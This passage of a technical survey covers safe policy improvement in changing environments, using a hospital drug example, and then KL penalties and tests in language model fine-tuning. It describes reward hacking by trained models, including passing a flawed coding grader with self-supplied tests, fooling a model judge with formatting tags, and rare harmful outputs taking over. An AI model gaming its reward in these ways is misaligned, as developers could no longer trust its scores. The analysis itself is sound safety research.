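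*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) had already forecast a policy's performance from its past trend, without modeling the environment. SPIN adds the confidence interval and the safety test. It assumes that performance follows a curve of the chosen kind, without sudden jumps, and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. Even then, its intervals are exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. The safety test is also stricter than necessary, since good and bad months usually affect both policies. Forecasting the difference in their performance would let those shared effects cancel.

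Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. They compared it with a similar test that assumes nothing changes, using a permitted error rate of 5%, and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm.

| Speed of change | SPIN: gain | SPIN: worse than baseline | Ordinary test: gain | Ordinary test: worse than baseline |
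|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 0.07 | 11.9% |

The ordinary test failed most often when the environment changed slowest, because faster change made the estimates more variable, which widened the confidence intervals and led the test to keep the baseline more often. SPIN's failure rate was much closer to the permitted 5% but slightly exceeded it at the two higher speeds. With no safety test, about 40% of results were worse than the baseline whenever the environment changed.

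The second problem simulated a diabetes patient whose sensitivity to insulin changes over time. The two methods improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%, even though this change in sensitivity can violate SPIN's main assumption.

Some changes recur instead of following a trend. If a ward is planning for January, last January may be a better guide than last autumn. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives weight only to records that share a chosen time feature with the target date, such as the season or the day of the week, and uses a fitted model to correct for other differences. A finer feature reduces bias but increases variance because fewer records match, so the method chooses the feature by estimating both from the log.

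They trained policies on a month of data from a video app and evaluated them on the next month's data. Their method reached an estimated value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for trend forecasting and 1.48 for a regression that ignored time. With ten runs per method and standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, these gaps are only about one standard error. In simulations, the method had no advantage when little of the change recurred, so it would not help with a resistant strain that the ward had never seen. The method also includes no test against a baseline.

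### Optimizing against a set of environments

A ward that can't forecast the change may still be able to bound its size and use that bound in the worst-case comparison of Petrik and colleagues. Their set of possible environments allows for estimation error of up to e(s,a) for each state-action pair, and the ward can enlarge it to cover later changes. If the new transition probabilities are within ε of the old ones, and the old ones are within e(s,a) of the estimates, then the new ones are within e(s,a) + ε of the estimates. A policy that performs at least as well as the baseline in every environment in the enlarged set will therefore do so after the change.

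Suppose treatment B saves 85% of patients in a log and the baseline treatment A saves 80%, with enough records to ignore estimation error. An ε of 0.04 lets each survival rate move by two points, so in the worst case B saves 83% and A saves 82%, and B is still better. With an ε of 0.06, B could fall to 82% while A rises to 83%, so the method would return the baseline. The break-even ε is 0.05. More data reduces e(s,a) but not ε. A log can't show how large ε will be, just as it can't show the size of the sensitivity parameter for hidden confounding.

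The practical algorithm of Petrik and colleagues doesn't carry over as easily, because it assumes no error in the transitions that follow the baseline's own actions. A new strain can change the effects of a well-recorded drug as easily as those of a rarely recorded one. A user who also adds ε to the error allowed for the baseline's actions must again either solve the exact, NP-hard problem or use the stricter test that compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best.

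The uncertainty set can also be far too pessimistic, because it allows every state-action pair to change in the most harmful direction at once. Knowing what can change makes the set smaller. In the battery-trading problem of Petrik and colleagues, the physics of charging is well understood, so only the transitions between ten price levels are uncertain, rather than the transitions for all 1,000 state-action pairs. Their experiments varied the amount of data in an unchanging environment, so they don't show how well the method works when the environment changes.

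*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, divides robust offline methods into those that change how the learner uses its data and those that generate altered next states for training. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a similar robust method for imitation, which learns a policy from demonstrations while allowing for changed dynamics. Its guarantee covers only the chosen set of environments, and the policy may reproduce unsafe behavior from the demonstrations.

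### Combining data from different settings

Sometimes no single dataset matches the new environment, but each of several matches part of it. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine two such datasets. The first has the right relationship between actions and outcomes for each value of some recorded variable W, but the wrong mix of W. The second has the right mix but the wrong outcomes. If the action doesn't affect W, then

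$$\mathbb{E}^*[Y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)]=\sum_w \mathbb{E}^{(1)}[Y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a),w]\;P^{(2)}(w\mid x)$$

In the drug example, W is the strain at admission. A registry from other hospitals might supply the survival rates for each drug and strain, while the ward's recent admissions show that half of infections are now resistant. If those recent patients received an older version of the drugs, only their strain counts are useful, not their outcomes. Combining the two sources gives 65% survival for A and 75% for B, while the registry alone, with 10% resistance, gives 85% for A and 79% for B.

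The survival rates in the first dataset are biased if hidden information influenced the treatments. Liao and colleagues correct this bias with instrumental variables. They then build confidence sets for their estimates and choose the policy that does best in the worst case those sets allow.

In a simulated problem with four states, four actions, five steps and a hidden confounder, the gap between the sequential version's learned policy and the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 trajectories per source to 0.005 with 32,000. Without the instruments, the gap stalled near 0.055. With the first source alone, it stalled between 0.02 and 0.04, and pooling the data left it near 0.44. These simplified methods also got worse as episodes became longer, while the full method did not.

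The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design. A hospital would have to know which relationships stay the same in the new setting, which it can't check without outcomes from that setting. The sequential theory also assumes normally distributed transitions with a known variance, and enough data on the actions the best policy would take. Its guarantee is relative to the best policy that uses the recorded state, so doctors who also see unrecorded signs could still do better.

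### People adapt and frozen copies do not

Doctors who see drug A failing will start to prescribe something else, but a policy that copies their logged habits will keep prescribing drug A. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual product of offline learning as a static decision rule, with no way to correct mistakes through further experience.

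Suppose the ward had adopted a better policy than "always A", using a rapid resistance test to decide whether to give A for the ordinary strain or B for the resistant one.

| Survival | 10% resistant | 50% resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test-guided policy | 88% | 80% |
| Frozen copy of the doctors' logged habits | 82% | 70% |
| Doctors who notice the change and switch to B | 82% | 75% |

A hospital might plan to return to the baseline if survival drops below the old average of 82%. When resistance spreads, survival under the test-guided policy falls to 80%, which triggers the switch. If the baseline is the frozen copy, survival then drops to 70%. Returning control to the doctors would lower survival less, but keeping the new policy is best in this case.

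If a candidate policy fails the high-confidence test, the doctors stay in charge, and they can adapt to the change. Baseline bootstrapping instead builds a frozen copy of the doctors' earlier policy into the new one wherever records are scarce. A change may bring more patients into states that were rare in the log, and the copied part would then decide for more of them.

Adaptation also makes "no worse than the doctors" ambiguous, because it could mean the doctors as they were during logging or as they would be now. The log provides evidence only about the first. How much adaptation helps depends on how quickly doctors notice a change and whether they respond well. They might, for example, abandon a good drug after a few unlucky cases. If the software makes all the decisions for several years, the doctors may be slower to notice that a treatment has stopped working.

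Another option is to let the copy keep learning. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) treats such shifts as inevitable, so it trains a robot's policy to be robust before deployment and keeps updating it afterward. But the original guarantee doesn't cover the updated policies. Testing each update at the 5% level still leaves a risk of accepting a bad one, and that risk accumulates over updates, as it does in repeated high-confidence improvement.

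### Changes that the new policy causes

The new policy may change the environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives examples of recommendations that alter what people like and traffic directions that move congestion elsewhere. In *performative* reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. A log records the environment as it was under the old policy, so it can't show how the new policy will perform once the environment has responded.

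In the drug example, heavy use of A might spread resistance. Suppose the resistant share stays at 10% while at most half of patients receive A, then rises steadily to 50% as use of A expands to all patients. "Always A" looks three points better in the log, but adopting it lowers survival from 82% to 65%. A small randomized trial would not reveal this. If 5% of patients always received A and the others continued as before, resistance would rise only to 12%. Survival would be 84% among the trial patients and about 81% among the others, so the trial would seem to confirm the improvement.

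Retraining on new data doesn't solve the problem either. At 50% resistance, the data favor giving everyone B. Resistance then falls back to 10%, and the data favor A again. The only *performatively stable* policy, meaning one that is optimal in the environment it produces, gives A to about 69% of patients. Under this policy, resistance is 25% and each drug saves 77.5% of the patients who receive it, so no switch looks worthwhile, but survival is lower than under the original policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out more generally that repeated retraining is meant to find a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

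Mandal shows that even stability can be impossible to guarantee. If the environments that different policies produce have transition probabilities within ε of one another, no algorithm that learns only from the trajectories of deployed policies can guarantee a stability gap smaller than the order of γε/(1 − γ). More data doesn't lower this limit. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, values lie between 0 and 20 and the limit is about 0.19, ignoring constants. The guarantee for Mandal's own algorithm has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, which gives a bound of 76 on the same scale. That bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible value.

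### Monitoring and returning to the baseline

Hospitals can watch for these changes after deployment, but if survival falls below the old average, the cause could be a bad policy or a more dangerous strain. To tell which, hospitals can keep a random group of patients on the baseline and compare their survival with that of patients treated under the new policy over the same period.

Such comparisons are slow. In the drug example, with 50% resistance, survival is 65% under the new policy and 70% under the baseline. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 1,080 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A ward with 500 patients a year would need more than four years to enroll them, and about 54 extra patients would die in the new policy's group. If the policy causes the resistance, the baseline group suffers from it too, so the comparison understates the harm.

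Monitoring a known cause is much faster, but it detects only changes that someone thought to measure. If the ward tests 30 patients for resistance and sounds an alarm at eight or more positive results, the probability of a false alarm is below 1% when the true share with resistance is 10%. The alarm would almost certainly sound if that share rose to 50%.

Once the alarm sounds, the ward must decide whether its old data are still useful. Suppose it has 50 recent records of a treatment that saves about 80% of patients, and 1,000 older ones. Estimating the survival rate from the recent records alone gives a typical error of about 5.7 percentage points. Using the old records alone gives a typical error of about 3.3 points if survival has shifted by three points, and about 10 if it has shifted by ten. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) points out that an earlier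 method for combining old and new data can do worse than ignoring the old data when the shift is large.

Returning to the baseline may also fail to restore its old results. If "always A" has raised resistance to 50%, going back to half A and half B gives 70% survival at first, and survival returns to 82% only if resistance falls to its old level.

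## The reference model as a baseline in language model fine-tuning

Developers of language models usually start from a model that already behaves acceptably and fine-tune it, which means training it further to raise its score. The starting model is the *reference model*, and in most cases it has already learned to imitate good written answers. Developers usually keep the new model close to the reference model by penalizing departures from it. In this setting, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the reference model is the baseline policy.

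Unlike the ward, the developers can sample thousands of answers from an untested model without hurting anyone, so they don't need a log to find out what the model would do. But they lack a reliable measure of whether the answers are good. Training uses a *proxy reward*, such as the score from a model of human preferences, an automatic check against a known solution, or an evaluation by another language model. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy reward by exploiting its errors.

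### The penalty and the policy it leads to

For each prompt x, the training objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where R̃ is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat of divergence. To find the best policy, define

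$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities under π* equals their ratio under the reference model multiplied by e to the power of their reward difference divided by β. If β is 0.1 and one output scores 0.3 more than the other, its relative probability rises about 20-fold. If both score the same, the ratio doesn't change.

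The formula provides a kind of improvement guarantee. The reference model's penalty is zero, so the optimum's proxy reward must exceed the reference model's by at least β × KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterizes the exact gain, which developers can estimate from the reference model's answers alone. The guarantee holds without slack or an error probability, but it applies only to the proxy reward.

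### Comparison with baseline bootstrapping

SPIBB also keeps a new policy close to an old one, but only where records are scarce. In the four-dose example, it kept dose B at the baseline's 30% because the estimated value of 0.9 came from only three records. The KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.2 raises B to 70%, and it would do the same if the 0.9 came from 3,000 records, because the penalty does not depend on how many records support a change. For the same reason, it leaves 13% of patients on dose A, although 90 records support moving them to C.

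The objective also has no δ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but we can't tell from β how likely the policy is to be worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a limit on the divergence when an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of answers accepted at the start. With half accepted and β = 0.05, the limit is 10 nats.

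That limits how far the model moves but doesn't ensure that it moves toward better answers. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, one right and one wrong. If the right kind were wrong and the wrong kind right, the checker would return the same verdicts and training would produce the same record. A correction that uses only this record and makes wrong answers rarer in the first case would therefore make right answers rarer in the second. Moya and colleagues prove that no such correction can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing right ones. The two wards with identical logs posed the same problem for hidden confounders, and the remedy is again outside information. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell while the checker's reward rose, and the researchers reversed the fall using audits of some of the accepted answers.

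Some recent methods do account for the quality of the evidence. GARDO, which fine-tunes image generators, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy, meaning those the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Disagreement between models therefore serves the same purpose as a low count. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. On a summarization task, this gave a higher peak score from a trusted judge than any KL penalty the paper tried. Other methods average several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the result approaches training on the ideal reward, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. But averaging can't remove an error that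 all the models share.

### Rare outputs under a KL limit

A limit of 10 nats allows a very rare output to become the usual one, even though it averages only 0.02 nats per word over a 500-word answer.

Suppose the reference model gives some harmful answer with probability p, and the new model gives it with probability q. Treating all other answers as a single outcome can't increase the divergence, so

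$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With p at one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8. The right-hand side is about 10.50 − 0.55 = 9.95 at q = 0.76, which is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit at q = 0.77, where it is 10.10. The probability of the harmful answer can therefore rise from one in a million to about 76%. A model reaches this figure by making that answer more likely and scaling down the probabilities of all the others in proportion.

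| KL limit (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 0.69 | 7% |
| 4.55 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.82 | 100% |

Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in any probability by the square root of half the divergence. This bound is informative only below 2 nats, because no probability can change by more than 1. At 10 nats, the bound is 2.2.

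Whether training would produce such a shift depends on the proxy. For the optimum to give the harmful answer 76% of the time, that answer must score 15β more than the others, or 0.75 more when β is 0.05. A coding problem that the reference model can't solve could create a gap that large. If honest attempts score 0 and a trick with probability one in a million scores 1, the optimum uses the trick 99.8% of the time. A real training run might never get there, because it has to sample the trick before it can reinforce it. There is about a 10% chance that the trick appears in 100,000 samples from the reference model. If it doesn't appear, the model avoids the trick mostly because training never sampled it, rather than because of the penalty.

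### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a developer would have to know about the proxy to guarantee a real improvement. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. As in safe policy improvement, the new policy must therefore do at least as well as the base policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the people behind the parked cars never get to work.

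Their theorem bounds the true improvement from below:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1$$

Each Δ is the new policy's gain over the base policy in one of the two rewards, each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy, and μ is the occupancy of a state-action pair, scaled so that the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part can account for a proxy gain of at most √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations, so any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward. The theorem assumes that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the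 new policy does.

Suppose the proxy approves half of a reference model's answers, and 90% of the approved answers and 10% of the others are truly good. The correlation r between approval and true quality is then 0.8. Two new models that give only approved answers would each gain one standard deviation of proxy reward over the reference model.

- The first model gives all the approved answers in their old proportions. Its χ² is 1, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 standard deviations, or 25 percentage points. At least 75% of its answers are therefore good. The actual figure is 90%.
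- The second model always gives one approved answer, which the reference model gave 1% of the time. Its χ² is 99 and the bound is about −6.2 standard deviations, which guarantees nothing. That caution is right, because 5% of the reference model's answers are approved but bad, and this could be one of them. All of the second model's answers would then be bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence. The two penalties limit rare outputs very differently. A χ² limit of 1 permits the first model but caps an output that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model at about one in 1,000. A KL limit of 0.69 nats, the smallest that permits the first model, would let the same output reach 7%. Capping it at one in 1,000 would require a KL limit of about 0.006 nats, which would rule out the first model.

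They also recommend measuring divergence between occupancies rather than between action distributions, because small changes in actions can add up. In a diabetes simulator whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The two measures are the same in ordinary chatbot fine-tuning, where each episode is one answer, but they differ once a model acts over many turns.

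The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
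| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed worse than its base policy. The insulin task shows the clearest benefit from using occupancy. On the language model task, the advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs, and the "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength for each result by checking the true reward, which a developer can't normally do.

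In principle, the developer can use the theorem to set the strength of the penalty, but only if r is known. Unlike a ward, which must guess the strength of hidden confounding, developers can estimate r to within a few hundredths by asking careful graders to score a few hundred of the reference model's answers. The estimate is only as good as the graders, but it measures the correlation under the reference model, which is the one the theorem uses.

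Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward compatible with r. With all gains in standard deviations, the worst case is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

For the first model above, this gives 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 percentage points, which equals the true gain. The old and new bounds are both positive when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the robust version certifies the same policies as the original theorem. However, it certifies larger gains and can rank policies differently. In experiments on five tasks, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case returns with the robust version than with the original method, and its results were more consistent as the correlation varied.

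### What the penalty does in practice

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training moved a model away from its reference, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Their curves shaped how developers think about this problem. They also found no measurable benefit from the KL penalty. Their models are now old, but this finding has held up in a newer setting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which notes the earlier finding, trained a model with 8 billion parameters against a judge that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. The paper tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and according to a stronger judge, all the resulting models hacked the reward in similar ways.

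Some developers have stopped penalizing KL divergence from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics with known answers. The penalty slows training, may not improve the result and prevents the model from moving far from its starting point. The Kimi team kept it because it made training more stable. Dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model judge, because these are easier to exploit than a rule.

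Strong penalties can work, but they have drawbacks. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted any answer that supplied its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The results below are for the system prompt they used in training, which told the model to act as a programmer.

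| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under all four prompts they tested, so keeping the reference model would have given nearly the same result. The last row shows their own method, which keeps the model close to the reference only when no system prompt is present and doesn't constrain it under the programmer prompt. They suggest that this discourages the trick everywhere, so that training rarely samples it and can't reinforce it. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference in hacking is much better established than the difference in accuracy.

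A penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. At the optimum, two answers with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, so if a tenth of the accepted answers were hacks before training, a tenth still are afterward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training with a small penalty had reduced hacking below its starting level. Raising β to 0.3 undid that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

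Ackermann and colleagues studied two alternatives. The first is to reset the reference by replacing it with the current model after a set number of training steps. For a model with 1 billion parameters on a summarization task, resets raised the share of summaries that a trusted reward model scored above a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two other models and made no real difference to a fourth. Each reset multiplies the optimum by another factor of e to the power R̃/β, so the optimum after i resets is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. Using a weaker penalty without resets didn't match the results, though, so the benefit seems to come from how training reaches the optimum. Resets do weaken the reference model's role as a baseline, because after ten of them the penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, and nothing in the objective refers to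 the model that people originally trusted.

The second alternative, *gradient regularization*, drops the reference altogether. It subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the proxy reward, which steers training away from sharp peaks where a small change in the model would cause a large change in score. The idea is that errors in the proxy tend to form such peaks. Here are their results for models with 1.5 billion parameters, except in the last column, where the model has 3 billion:

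| Penalty | School mathematics, rule-based reward | School mathematics, model as judge | General instructions, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.5% | 37.5% | 26.3% |
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% | 44.2% |
| KL | 72.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

The second column shows why dropping the KL term is safer with rules than with judges. Without any penalty, the model learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularization did best in all three columns. But a proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. In the extreme case Moya and colleagues give, a checker accepts every answer, right or wrong, so the gradient is zero and gradient regularization corrects nothing. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete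 words.

### Testing the new model against a limit or the reference

Penalties of either kind shape the candidate, but a developer needs a separate test to find out whether it is acceptable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) adapt the Seldonian approach to fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method first learns a reward score for helpfulness and a cost score for harm from separate human comparisons of answers.

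The developer trains the candidate model for high reward with a KL penalty, while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. The candidate then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the developer can return to the reference model.

The test needs no importance weights because the candidate produces the answers. This removes the problem that made tests of treatment policies require so much data.

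With a permitted error rate of 10%, none of 30 trials returned a model that broke the limit, which is just enough to put the error rate below 10% by the rule of three. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more harmless than those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. When Chittepu and colleagues tightened the cost limit, Safe RLHF broke it at the two strictest settings and their method didn't, although they ran each setting only once.

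The guarantee covers the learned cost, averaged over prompts like those in the test. It doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if users change how they phrase harmful requests. The limit of zero also has no fixed meaning, because human comparisons determine only differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but the new method leaves these out.

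Comparing the candidate's average cost with the reference model's on the same prompts would solve this, because the arbitrary constant cancels. It would also make the procedure a test of safe improvement. Developers could replace the cost model with human graders who mark each answer as acceptable or not. If the candidate does five percentage points better than the reference model, Hoeffding's lower bound on the difference rises above zero at about 2,400 prompts. Grading that many prompts is expensive but feasible, and the test doesn't require giving bad answers to real users.

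Such a test can reject a model but can't repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solutions it returns but can't regulate a model that a third party has already trained. A company that rents such a model through an online service can still use best-of-N sampling, in which a scorer picks the best of N answers, and test each value of N against the reference model.

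Best-of-N also limits the probability of rare outputs more tightly than its KL divergence alone would. An answer can win only if it is among the N answers drawn, so its probability can grow at most N-fold. With N = 256, a one-in-a-million answer reaches at most 0.026%. If no two answers tie, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 4.55 nats, and a KL limit of that size alone would allow the same answer to reach 38%.

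To choose N, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the improvement over N = 1 for every candidate N and compute lower bounds that hold for all of them at once. They multiply each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, record the largest standardized total across the candidates, and repeat. They then use a high percentile of these maxima to set the margin between each estimate and its lower bound. This accounts for the search over several values of N, and it gives tighter bounds than a Bonferroni correction because results for neighboring values are similar. They pick the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive.

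They prove that with enough data, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference model with probability close to 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user permits. Its value also approaches that of the best N on the list as the data grows. The proof relies on large samples, which is why some harmful choices remained in the school mathematics experiment. It also requires a true outcome, such as whether the solution was correct, for one logged answer per prompt, so the proxy is used only to choose answers. If the test finds no improvement, users get the reference model itself, whereas a failed KL penalty leaves them with a model that is only near it.

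## When the baseline is only an imitation of the trusted policy

A hospital may trust its doctors without knowing how likely they are to choose each dose. To keep a new policy close to theirs, it has to train a clone on their records and penalize departures from the clone. Developers do much the same when they fine-tune a language model that imitates human writing. The seventh premise is that a policy close to the clone is also close to the people. This can fail if the clone lacks information that the people had, but it can also fail when the records are complete.

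### Divergence has a direction

KL(π‖β), an average over actions drawn from π, is large when π often does things that β almost never does. It takes little account of things that only β does. This setting involves three divergences:

- Training the clone keeps KL(doctors‖clone) small, because the clone has to give a high probability to whatever the doctors did.
- The fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(new policy‖clone) small.
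- The hospital wants KL(new policy‖doctors) to be small.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that both of the divergences under control can be tiny while the one the hospital cares about is infinite. Their proof uses a biased coin. Suppose the doctors never give a certain overdose, the clone gives it 1% of the time, and the new policy is identical to the clone. Then

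$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{doctors}\,\|\,\text{clone})=\ln\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.01,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{clone})=0$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{doctors})=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1}=\infty$$

Replacing the 1% with any smaller positive number gives the same result. KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two points both being near a third doesn't guarantee that they are near each other.

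A clone of the doctors' policy might give an overdose to 1% of patients even if the doctors never do. If a flawed reward favors the overdose, a policy within a KL divergence of 1 nat from the clone can give it to 36% of patients, and a policy within 4.6 nats can give it to everyone. Both policies have infinite KL divergence from the doctors' policy, which means only that they sometimes do what the doctors never do.

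A clone gives some probability to unseen actions because that makes it a better predictor. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a standard formula that adds one imaginary record for each of the A possible actions:

$$\text{clone}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

Without the extra record, the clone would give unseen doses a probability of zero, and KL(doctors‖clone) would be infinite if a doctor ever used one. With ten dose categories, the formula gives these results for a dose that no doctor has given:

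| Records in the state | Clone's probability of the dose | Cost of always giving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.3 nats |
| 90 | 1% | 4.6 nats |
| 9,990 | 0.01% | 9.2 nats |

The protection grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. In a state the doctors never encountered, it stays at 2.3 nats however long the rest of the log is. Strict SPIBB would be safer here, because it can copy the clone's 1% probability but can't raise it while records are scarce.

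Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, but this is worse than a KL penalty. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy give the overdose to 10% of patients even if the reference is the doctors' exact policy. A KL penalty would work with an exact reference, because it is infinite for anything the reference never does.

### An optimizer in a new situation

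The formula above treats every state separately, but most clones generalize from one state to another. The main theorem in the 2024 paper covers an idealized clone that generalizes as carefully as possible. This clone, called *Solomonoff induction*, considers every computer program that could have produced the doctors' decisions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as decisions come in. The clone predicts the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can run this procedure, but it is a standard model of open-minded prediction.

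The argument has five steps.

1. Pick an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a patient older than 110.
2. For every program that predicts the doctors, write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts whatever actions maximize the reward.
3. The variant needs some extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for the best actions. If this takes Δ bits, the variant's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
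4. Until the event, each program and its variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. When the event happens, the variants still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The clone therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximizing actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizer gives it. Switching to reward maximization costs at most Δ ln 2 nats.

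Written out, the bound is

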